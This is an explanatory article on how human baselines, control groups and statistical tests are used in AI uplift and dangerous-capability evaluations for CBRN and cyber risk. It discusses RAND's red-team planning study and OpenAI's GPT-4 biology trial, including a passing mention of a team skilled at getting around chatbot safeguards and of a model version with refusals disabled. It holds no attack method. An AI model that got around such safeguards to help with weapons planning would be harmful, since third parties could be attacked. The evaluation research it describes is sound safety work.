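# Human Baselines and Control Groups in Evaluations of Dangerous AI Capabilities

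## What uplift and capability evaluations compare

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can achieve at a task. Developers and governments use these studies to examine dangerous capabilities, especially help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Related tests give the whole task to the AI and compare its score with those of human experts. Both methods help a company decide whether it can release a new model and with which safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, limits on who gets access, or tighter security around the model's files.

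*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon whose result fed into that decision. The trial recruited about 530 people without a completed degree in the relevant science. They wrote plans for invented scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some with only ordinary internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The model made a material difference only in the radiological domain, one of four tested. Amazon then added training data aimed at that weakness, updated its content filter and ran the test again. The changed model stayed below the thresholds, and Amazon then deployed it more broadly.

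### Thresholds worded as comparisons

Most large developers commit in advance to capability thresholds, the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds for weapons are nearly always comparisons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help a novice could have had anyway, which OpenAI takes to be unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release a model at this level until it judges that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses the same wording.

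Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Its threshold for novel weapons is more specific, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" here means, for example, with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts additional expected harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its weaponization thresholds on how much uplift a model provides. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve developers' policies by an independent evaluation group,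 Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" to, among others, someone with a science or engineering education.

These sentences depend heavily on the words "meaningful" and "significantly", and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attaches a number to them there. The baseline is often vague too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes many thresholds for not specifying whether the comparison group has AI help of its own.

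Still, evaluations should be comparative, because libraries and search engines also help people with dangerous projects, and a release adds only the help that the model gives beyond them. The Amazon trial shows that a model can give expert-level answers without giving much uplift. Expert graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the domain. The share was highest in chemistry, yet Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift there.

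### People with AI, and AI alone

An uplift trial compares people who have the model under test with people who do not, and researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. The people without the model are the control group, and the tools and help they may use instead are the comparator. Choosing the comparator is hard, and the choice has a large effect on the result. Both groups come from the same pool of recruits, do the same tasks in the same weeks, and have the same graders. So if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely reason.

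When the AI works alone, there is no control group. Researchers instead compare its score with a human baseline, which is measured human performance on the same task. Often someone else measured that baseline earlier, on people with different pay and motivation. Researchers can't use random assignment for this comparison because they can't assign a participant to be a human or an AI. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for a developer to fill in, uses baselines this way. It lists human experts at 79 percent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols and sets the alarm level well below expert performance as a precaution.

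A human baseline shows whether an AI can do a job, but not how much a person would gain from having the AI. A model that scores below experts may still improve novices' performance a lot, because novices start so low. Novices may gain little from a model that beats experts on a written test if they do not know what to ask or cannot carry out the answer at a laboratory bench.

Different thresholds therefore call for different comparisons. For automated AI research, Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google asks whether a model could fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost. Both questions concern what the AI can do on its own. OpenAI words its High level for the same subject as an uplift threshold. The model must help OpenAI's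 researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. A few thresholds involve no comparison with humans. OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks, for example, describes what a model can find and exploit without human intervention.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition can reveal when participants merely pass on the model's output, which an ordinary trial cannot do. If the AI does as well without them, the threat does not depend on the user's skill.

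The change measured in an uplift study can be zero or negative, although the word "uplift" suggests an improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* because some trials find that people with AI do no better than people without it.

### The statistics, in one invented trial

Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task. A computer randomly assigns 100 to use an AI model and a search engine, and the other 100, the control group, to use only the search engine. In the
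 AI group 35 people succeed, compared with 20 in the control group.

The difference in success rates is 15 percentage points. The risk ratio, a term from epidemiology in which "risk" means the chance of the outcome, is 35 divided by 20, or 1.75. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure of uplift because it is easy to grasp and can be used across tasks scored in different units. But its meaning depends on the control group's success rate. If 20 percent of the control group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 5, and it reaches 5 only if everyone with the model succeeds. If 2 percent of the control group succeeds, a ratio of 5 means that only 10 percent of people with the model succeed. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself. It is safer to report both the ratio and the difference.

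Another 200 volunteers would have given somewhat different results. The standard error expresses how much the difference would typically vary from one such trial to the next:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.062

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 15-point difference, from about 3 to 27 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is wide enough to be consistent with a model that barely raises the success rate or one that more than doubles it.

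If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time. This probability is the p-value, written p = 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the model is harmless.

A trial like this can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a statistically significant result for a model that has no effect. At a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty trials of such a model will produce a false positive, with half of these showing uplift and half showing that the model hinders participants. A false negative is a non-significant result for a model that does provide uplift. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, given a true effect of a stated size.

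Trials often have less statistical power than people expect. If the true success rates are 20 and 35 percent, a trial with 100 people per group detects the difference about two-thirds of the time. If the true rates are 20 and 30 percent, it detects the difference only 37 percent of the time. Detecting the larger difference 95 percent of the time takes about 230 people per group. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants across all groups.

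### What medicine worked out first

Randomized trials developed in medical research, as did the tools for a problem that uplift trials share. For many illnesses a working drug already exists, and doctors cannot ethically give gravely ill patients a placebo instead. Researchers therefore test a new drug against the existing one, which is called an active comparator. Often the maker aims to show only that the new drug works as well as the old one, which is enough if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

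A trial can easily find no difference between two treatments by accident. If patients skip doses, clinics enroll people who do not have the disease, or nurses measure the outcome carelessly, the treatments can look alike even when one is much worse. A developer that hopes to show its model adds nothing is in the same position as a drug maker that hopes to show its new drug is no worse than an existing one. If the volunteers hardly use the model, or the task is too hard for anybody, the groups with and without the model will score the same and the model will look safe.

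Medicine dealt with this mainly by reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary superiority test, like the one in the invented trial, researchers start by assuming no difference and look for evidence of one. In a non-inferiority test, they start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least some margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and need data that refute this. The corresponding test for an AI model starts from the assumption that uplift is at least as large as the margin.

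A carelessly run trial can still miss a real effect. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect an effect of the relevant size if there is one. Researchers can check it with a positive control, a group that receives help already known to work. If that group does no better than the control group, the trial lacked assay sensitivity.

The terms blinding, endpoint and estimand come from the same source. Blinding keeps participants, graders or analysts from knowing who was in which group, so that their expectations do not bias the results. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial compares between groups. When evaluators cannot measure the outcome that matters, as with a real attack, they have to use a surrogate endpoint, such as the grade given to a plan. An estimand is an exact statement of the effect in question, specifying the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome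 measure. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" is not yet an estimand, because it does not specify all of these.

### The two errors do not cost the same

If a trial misses real uplift, the developer may release a model without the safeguards it needed, and an attack could then harm people who had no part in the decision. A false alarm costs the developer money and causes delays. It also burdens honest users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions the filter refuses. To reduce this burden, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Google advises against stricter security at its cyberattack threshold partly because of the "costs to innovation".

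The imbalance lowers the amount of evidence that should trigger action. Suppose a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm and the safeguards work. Then adding them is worthwhile whenever the probability of real uplift is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Nobody knows the true ratio, and for a weapon that could kill thousands it may be far higher than twenty. OpenAI applies similar reasoning when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. It used this standard when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, having rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models one level lower. Under the 2025 framework, that finding requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

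Methodologists disagree about how statistical standards should reflect this imbalance. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed effect worse than a false alarm, and ask for at least 95 percent power at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005, to keep out fragile findings. In the invented trial, the stricter threshold would turn p = 0.02 into a negative result. If the true success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, the chance of detecting the rise would fall from two in three to one in three. A research literature with a replication problem has good reason to be that strict. In a release decision, however, the stricter threshold guards against what is usually the less harmful error and makes the worse one more likely, unless the researchers also recruit many more people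 (about 350 per group instead of 230 for 95 percent power in this example).

The rule in the Amazon trial also makes false alarms rarer and misses more likely, because uplift had to meet several conditions to count as material. Gupta and colleagues required it to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, and to equal at least a tenth of the scoring range. It had to pass both tests when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and again when they used the model to revise an existing plan. In the chemical domain, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans by an amount close to the threshold, but this did not count as material uplift. Amazon softened the rule in practice by adding safeguards where results had approached a threshold as well as where they had met one.

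## Choosing what the unassisted group may use

The Amazon trial gave its control group ordinary internet search. If Amazon had also given that group a freely downloadable AI model, the group's plans would probably have been better and the new model's measured uplift smaller. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the control group could use, and researchers disagree about what to allow. Paskov and colleagues heard of some control groups that were limited to basic internet search and others that could consult human experts.

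### Writing the question down first

Drug trials have the same problem, and regulators have a procedure for it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common rules for testing medicines, wrote the procedure, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the American edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under this guidance, researchers settle the estimand before they design the trial, because it determines whom they recruit, what they measure and which other treatments they allow. In addition to the elements listed earlier, they choose a summary that compares the groups and decide how to handle "intercurrent events", which are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means, such as a patient taking a second drug.

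Take the question "Does model M help novices with laboratory work?" Several quite different trials could answer it, and their answers could differ. An estimand would make it precise:

- Treatment: four weeks' access to M with its safeguards off, plus the ordinary internet and a day of training in using the model.
- Alternative: four weeks with the internet and no AI.
- Population: adults who have taken university biology courses but never worked in a laboratory.
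- Variable: whether the person completes a harmless laboratory task within the four weeks.
- Summary: the difference between the two groups' success rates.

The most likely intercurrent event is that someone in the control group uses AI anyway. Under what the guideline calls a treatment policy strategy, researchers count that person's result as it stands. The trial then estimates what M adds for people who will use other AI if they can get it. Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate how the person would have done without AI. This requires extra assumptions because nobody observed that result.

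The treatment policy strategy analyzes participants in their assigned group even if they broke the rules. FDA guidance warns that in non-inferiority trials this can make two groups look alike for reasons unrelated to how similar the treatments are. In an uplift trial, that error makes the model look safer than it is. Excluding control participants who used a chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because they may be the most stuck or the most determined, and without them the control group no longer matches the AI group.

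A person with access to M who gives up on it after two days is also an intercurrent event. The researchers should count that person's result if they want to know what access does for ordinary novices. If they want to know what a persistent user could achieve, they shouldn't count the result as it stands and need a hypothetical strategy here too.

### Six possible comparators

When a control group has more useful help, more of its members usually succeed, so the measured uplift is smaller.

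Measured uplift is largest when the control group has only books. If the AI group also has the internet, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the internet, so the result includes much that a search engine alone would provide. The comparison is also unrealistic, because hardly anyone planning an attack is limited to books. It can still be informative if it shows no difference between the groups, since that suggests that lack of information was not what held people back.

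Giving the control group the internet but blocking all AI shows how much the model adds to what people could do before chatbots. This is the closest practical match to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools and Google's baseline without generative AI. Measured uplift is high, though lower than against a control group limited to books. But today's web has papers, forum answers and AI-written pages that did not exist in 2021, so the control group may do somewhat better than a group in 2021 would have, which would make the measured uplift a little too small.

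If the control group may use the internet as it is now, the trial measures uplift over what a person can do with ordinary searches today. Search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, so this group gets some AI help even without seeking it. That help lowers the measured uplift by an amount that the researchers do not control and that the search company can change during the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites a definition of uplift as relative to "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Under that definition, the baseline changed when search engines added AI summaries.

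If the control group can use an openly downloadable model, the study measures how much a new release adds to help that is already permanently available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot revoke existing copies. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. If the best downloadable model is good, the measured uplift will be small. The study will overstate the uplift unless the control group has the strongest such model, with its safeguards removed, and its members get as much training as those in the AI group.

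Giving the control group the developer's previous model is convenient for the developer and shows what the upgrade changes, but it will often produce a smaller uplift than any other choice of control. The comparison understates the new model's uplift if filters stop attackers from getting the previous model's help but the control group uses an unfiltered copy, because the control group then gets help that attackers never had.

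If the control group has a human tutor, the trial tests whether the model can replace an expert who is willing to teach. The control group may well beat the AI group, so the measured uplift can be negative. That would not mean the model is harmless, because most would-be attackers cannot find a specialist to teach them, and much of the worry about AI is that a model might take the specialist's place. A tutored group is therefore more useful as an additional comparison than as the only control group.

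To see how much the choice matters, suppose that 35 percent of novices succeed with the model and a search engine, as in the earlier example, and that researchers recruit six control groups from the same pool.

| The control group has | Control group's success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 8% | +27 points | 4.4 |
| Internet, all AI blocked | 20% | +15 points | 1.75 |
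| Internet with AI summaries | 25% | +10 points | 1.4 |
| Internet and a downloadable model | 31% | +4 points | 1.13 |
| Internet and the developer's previous model | 33% | +2 points | 1.06 |
| Internet and a human tutor | 45% | −10 points | 0.78 |

The model is the same in every row. Depending on which row it cites, the developer could truthfully say that the model more than quadruples novices' success or that it hardly affects their success.

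The comparator also affects how many people a trial needs. A trial needs about 60 people per group to detect the difference 95 percent of the time if the comparator is books, and about 3,600 per group if it is the downloadable model. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total. A trial of ordinary size against a strong comparator will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if the 4-point difference is real.

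### What drug trials use active comparators for

If the control group has an AI model of its own, that model is an active comparator. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), another ICH guideline, generally rules out a placebo where an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. For example, a placebo-controlled trial of a clot-dissolving drug after a heart attack would be unethical. A short placebo-controlled trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure might be acceptable if they know what they are agreeing to. Researchers also use active comparators when they want to know which of two drugs is better, since testing one drug against a placebo gives little useful information about how it compares with the other.

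A trial that compares a new drug with an old one measures only the new drug's effect relative to the old one, while a placebo trial measures its whole effect. Researchers can measure both by running three groups, with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo.

Patients on a placebo often receive treatment too. In an "add-on" trial, everyone gets the standard therapy, and researchers add the new drug for one group and a placebo for the other. Most uplift trials resemble this design, because both groups have the internet and one also has the model. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that people use language models alongside many other tools rather than in place of a single older one, so the design suits AI well.

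Two working drugs differ less than a drug and a placebo, so active-comparator trials need more patients. For the same reason, an uplift trial needs more novices when the control group can use a downloadable model. The comparison must also be fair. FDA guidance warns against giving the old drug at too low a dose, or testing it on patients who have already failed to respond to it. An uplift trial would be similarly unfair if it gave the control group an older model without training them to use it, or recruited people who had already tried that model on such tasks and failed.

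Researchers who give the control group an AI model do so for realism, because attackers could use one too. The usual ethical reason for an active comparator does not apply, since withholding a chatbot from a volunteer for a few weeks does no serious harm.

The more serious difference is that a tie with an existing AI model does not show that the new model is acceptably safe. The comparator in a non-inferiority drug trial is generally a drug that regulators already accept for the illness, so it is good news if the new drug works equally well. An AI model can be chosen as the comparator merely because it is available, even if nobody has shown that the help it gives attackers is tolerable. If that help is dangerous, a new model that helps them equally well is dangerous too.

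Drug researchers also know roughly how well the old drug works. Under the guideline, they should have earlier trials in which it reliably beat a placebo, and they should be wary of old evidence when medical practice has changed. For instance, new procedures for reopening blocked arteries might have changed how much clot-dissolving drugs help. AI models change within months, and often nobody has run a trial comparing the older model with no AI. If the new model then ties with the older one, the total uplift remains unknown unless the trial also includes a group without AI.

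### The dispute over marginal risk

Disagreements about comparators are often about which risk matters. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. A paper by Kapoor and colleagues made the idea prominent in the debate over open models. Some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a danger should first name the threat and the likely attackers, and describe the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. They should then present evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenses could adapt, and state their assumptions.

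They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. That judgment concerned the models of early 2024, long before OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because older tools took more skill. They also said their framework was not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits and leaves out risks that nobody has foreseen.

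Developers have since applied the idea to each other's models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to the idea, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft counted a model's uplift over available tools, including open-weight models. Google allowed itself to adjust security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. In *updating our preparedness framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

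OpenAI uses two baselines. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and may then look at rivals' current models to decide how strong its safeguards should be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines, and criticizes developers for being inconsistent about which one they mean.

The table illustrates the argument for the post-AI baseline. If 31 percent of novices can already succeed with a downloadable model, withholding the new model lowers the success rate by at most 4 points and denies it to every honest user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends lighter measures for open models well below the frontier. It also cautions that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the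 model in ways that weaken its protections.

The best reply is that a rival's dangerous model makes a second one harmless only under conditions that may not hold. According to Williams and colleagues, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely. The company would also have to judge from outside how capable the rival's model is and how well it is protected. This would be hard, given that Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the forum post *marginal risk is bs* also warn that small increases in risk can add up.

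This reply is stronger against comparisons with a rival's closed service than against comparisons with downloadable models, because outsiders can test a downloadable model thoroughly and its developer cannot withdraw it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to make a similar distinction. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparison with open models for security measures, but as unclear about other safety measures.

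Supporters of the pre-AI baseline point out that an attack's victims face the total risk, whichever model added the last part of it. A fixed baseline also gives everyone the same standard from year to year. The strongest objection is that no single developer controls the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in 2025 that fixed historical standards could handicap development if other companies go ahead with weaker safeguards.

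Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new version sets out what the whole industry would need to do and what Anthropic itself plans to do.

That is a fair objection to promising to keep the total risk low, but a company that cannot lower a risk can still measure and report it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as meaning that Anthropic's regular risk reports should cover the total even when a model adds little to what rivals already offer.

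In the invented example, people using the new model do 15 points better than people using the internet without AI. The downloadable model already accounts for 11 of those points, and the new release adds the other 4. A trial with both control groups measures all three differences. A government deciding how much to spend on defenses needs the 15-point figure. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs the 4-point figure, but should not publish it alone. If the budget allows only one control group, the one without AI is the better choice, because the trial needs far fewer people and its result includes the danger from models that are already out.

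### Three conditions, and a call for conventions

The three-condition design from Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT tests people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. People working alone keep web search and other common tools, and people with the AI use the interface that real users would have. Besides the uplift ratio, the design includes a synergy ratio to show whether the person contributes anything. This ratio divides the result for people with the AI by the higher of the other two results. A ratio above 1 means that person and model achieve more together than either does alone.

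Suppose people alone succeed 20 percent of the time and people with the model succeed 35 percent of the time. If the AI alone succeeds 25 percent of the time, the synergy ratio is 35 divided by 25, or 1.4, so the users improve on the AI's results. If the AI alone succeeds 50 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.7, so the users make the results worse. The uplift ratio is 35 divided by 20, or 1.75, in both cases. In the second case it badly understates the danger, because an attacker could do better by just following the model's answers. For laboratory work, this comparison can cover only planning and advice, unless the AI can operate the equipment.

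Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to vary, where possible, the factors that might increase uplift, including users' training and practice, the tools connected to the model, and any specialized retraining of the model. Their guidance on the comparator is less helpful. Their unassisted group has web search but no AI assistance, and these requirements conflict now that search results contain AI summaries. The three conditions also don't measure marginal risk, which would require another group with an existing model.

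The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want the field to settle these choices by convention. They suggest that each study state which tool or way of working the model displaces, and that common settings, such as academic research, have a standard set of permitted tools. They also want the control group to match the threshold that the result will inform. McCaslin and colleagues already make a comparable request for tests that an AI takes alone, asking developers that report no human baseline to explain why and describe what they used instead.

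If each company matched its control groups to its own thresholds, two otherwise identical trials could report different uplift for the same model. OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021 implies a control group without a chatbot. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons mentions the AI models of 2023, which implies a control group with one of those models, if any is still available.

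## Why a non-significant difference does not show that a model is safe

Even with a sensible control group, a trial that finds no statistically significant uplift does not show that the model adds nothing. The result may be non-significant because the model makes no difference that matters, or because the trial was too small, or its results too variable, to detect a difference that does matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature to read "not significant" as "no effect".

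Developers have an incentive to run small trials, because the easiest way to find no significant uplift is to recruit very few people. If a model raised novices' success rate from 20 to 35 percent, an ordinary trial with 20 volunteers per group instead of 100 would miss that effect about four times in five.

### Two tests with opposite starting points

Write p(AI) for the true success rate of people with the model and p(control) for that of people without it. The two tests are:

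- **Superiority test.** Researchers start from p(AI) − p(control) ≤ 0, meaning no uplift. They reject this if the lower confidence limit for the difference lies above 0.
- **Test against a margin.** Researchers start from p(AI) − p(control) ≥ Δ, meaning that uplift is at least the margin Δ. They reject this only if the upper confidence limit lies below Δ.

The examples here use a margin of 10 percentage points, purely for illustration, since choosing Δ is a hard problem of its own.

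A trial with too little data usually fails to reject its starting assumption. In a superiority test, that assumption is "no uplift", so a weak trial makes the model look harmless. In a test against a margin, the assumption is "too much uplift", so a weak trial usually doesn't give the developer the result it wants, and the developer has a reason to recruit more people. The invented model's true uplift is 15 points, which is over the margin. With 20 volunteers per group, it would pass a test against the margin only about 3 percent of the time if the researchers use the upper limit of a 90% interval.

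The reversed test still needs assay sensitivity, which is the ability to detect an effect if there is one. If the volunteers in a large trial barely use the model, the trial will produce a narrow interval close to zero, and even a dangerous model will pass.

The test against a margin is a drug non-inferiority test with the direction reversed. In a drug trial, success means that a patient recovers, and researchers worry that the new drug cures too few people. Their null hypothesis is new − old ≤ −Δ, and to reject it, the lower confidence limit for the difference must lie above −Δ. In an uplift trial, success is something an attacker wants, so researchers worry that the group with the model does too well, and the upper confidence limit must lie below Δ.

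Some claims need both a lower and an upper limit on the difference between groups. *Equivalence Tests* explains the usual method, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). Researchers set two bounds, such as −10 and +10 points. If they can reject both a difference of −10 points or lower and a difference of +10 points or higher, they call the groups equivalent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the same rule using intervals, requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the bounds for a test at the 5% level.

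Vaccaro and colleagues recommend TOST whenever an uplift study finds no significant difference. For a release decision, the upper test alone is enough, because a model that makes attackers worse at their task is no reason to hold it back. TOST is useful when a difference in either direction would matter. For example, a developer might want to show that an updated model helps users as much as its predecessor did, and no more, so that results from an old trial still apply.

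### Where the interval can lie

An interval can include only 0, only Δ, both, or neither. Three of these four patterns can come from the same observed difference. Suppose 20 percent of the control group and 22 percent of the AI group succeed, and only the size of the trial varies.

- With 100 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +13 points. It includes both 0 and the margin, so the trial is inconclusive. The model might do nothing, or it might add more than the developer considers acceptable.
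- With 1,000 per group, it runs from about −2 to +6. It includes 0 but excludes the margin. This is the result that supports a claim of safety, at least for this task and these people.
- With 5,000 per group, it runs from about 0.4 to 3.6. The uplift is statistically significant, and it is also below the margin. A superiority test would sound an alarm over a model that the developer had agreed in advance to tolerate.

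The fourth pattern is an interval above 0 that extends past the margin, like the one from 3 to 27 points in the original invented trial. That trial shows uplift but does not establish whether the uplift is too large. If the entire interval lies above the margin, the trial shows that it is.

The phrase "no significant difference" alone could describe either trial. Readers often took the results of two well-known early studies for the pattern in the second trial.

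### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study at the research organization RAND in which fifteen teams of three people played attackers. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four invented scenarios, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Every team had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

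The main comparison used 12 of the 15 teams, four with only the internet and eight with a chatbot. The other three had chatbots but a different mix of skills. The eight teams with chatbots scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the four without (p = 0.64).

RAND published each team's score, which is enough to calculate a 95% interval for the difference in average score between teams with a chatbot and internet-only teams. The interval runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points for the two chatbots together, and from about −1.8 to +2.0 for LLM A alone, which compares four teams with four others. The average internet-only plan scored 3.5, close to "significant flaws" on RAND's scale. Two more points would bring it to 5.5, between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws". The study could not rule out an improvement of that size from LLM A.

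Combining the chatbots also makes the result look more reassuring than it should, because an attacker could choose the more useful one. LLM B's teams scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, which pulled down the joint average.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may be an overstatement because the study covered only planning. The confidence intervals are another reason to suspect overstatement. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues more cautiously describe finding no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans. They also concede that participants' lack of expertise or flaws in the study's design could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous.

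RAND did have better evidence than its p-value. The chat logs showed that LLM A refused many detailed questions and that its users went back to search engines. No plan scored in the range RAND labeled satisfactory. A team added late, whose members were experienced in getting around chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, but fewer experts graded its plan, and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered other teams' scores. Even that team's success in biology seems to have come from careful reading of published papers. Independently of the p-value, all this suggests that the chatbots of 2023, with their refusals in place, were not much use to these teams.

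### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers.

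On a 10-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. The average completeness score rose by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant and summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The dispute is about how OpenAI concluded that the difference was not significant. OpenAI had tested several measures on several tasks in two groups of people, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one will come out significant by chance. If a model has no effect, ten independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value would have to fall below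 0.005. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that correcting for multiple comparisons was a mistake. The correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. This study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, and one test would have answered it. Marcus did not think OpenAI had done this deliberately, but he thought it had underreported a risk as a result.

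Marcus is right that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't make sense for deciding whether GPT-4 helps at all, though it does for finding out which of the five tasks it helps with. Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Marcus notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the stronger biologists happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on all five. Marcus also cites a fourfold increase on one task, where four of 25 experts with the model reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points, and Marcus picked the task after seeing the results.

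OpenAI did not publish standard deviations for these averages, but we can roughly reconstruct the uncertainty from the footnote. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the standard error of that gain can be at most about 0.52 for it to pass an uncorrected one-sided test with 25 people per group. The upper end of a 95% interval for the gain is then between 0.88 and about 1.9 points.

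So "at most a mild uplift" was too strong, because OpenAI had neither reported an upper limit on the uplift nor decided how much would count as mild. The Amazon trial treated a statistically significant gain of a tenth of the scoring range as material. On a scale from 1 to 10 that is 0.9 points, almost exactly what OpenAI's experts gained on average. With an observed gain so close to 0.9, a trial the size of OpenAI's could not show that the true uplift was lower.

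OpenAI's report anticipated part of this criticism. It said that the sample was only large enough to detect very large effects, and that standard methods aim to prevent false positives, although missing a real effect may do far more harm in this field. It also cited the fact that every participant learns something about biological threats as a reason to keep the trial small.

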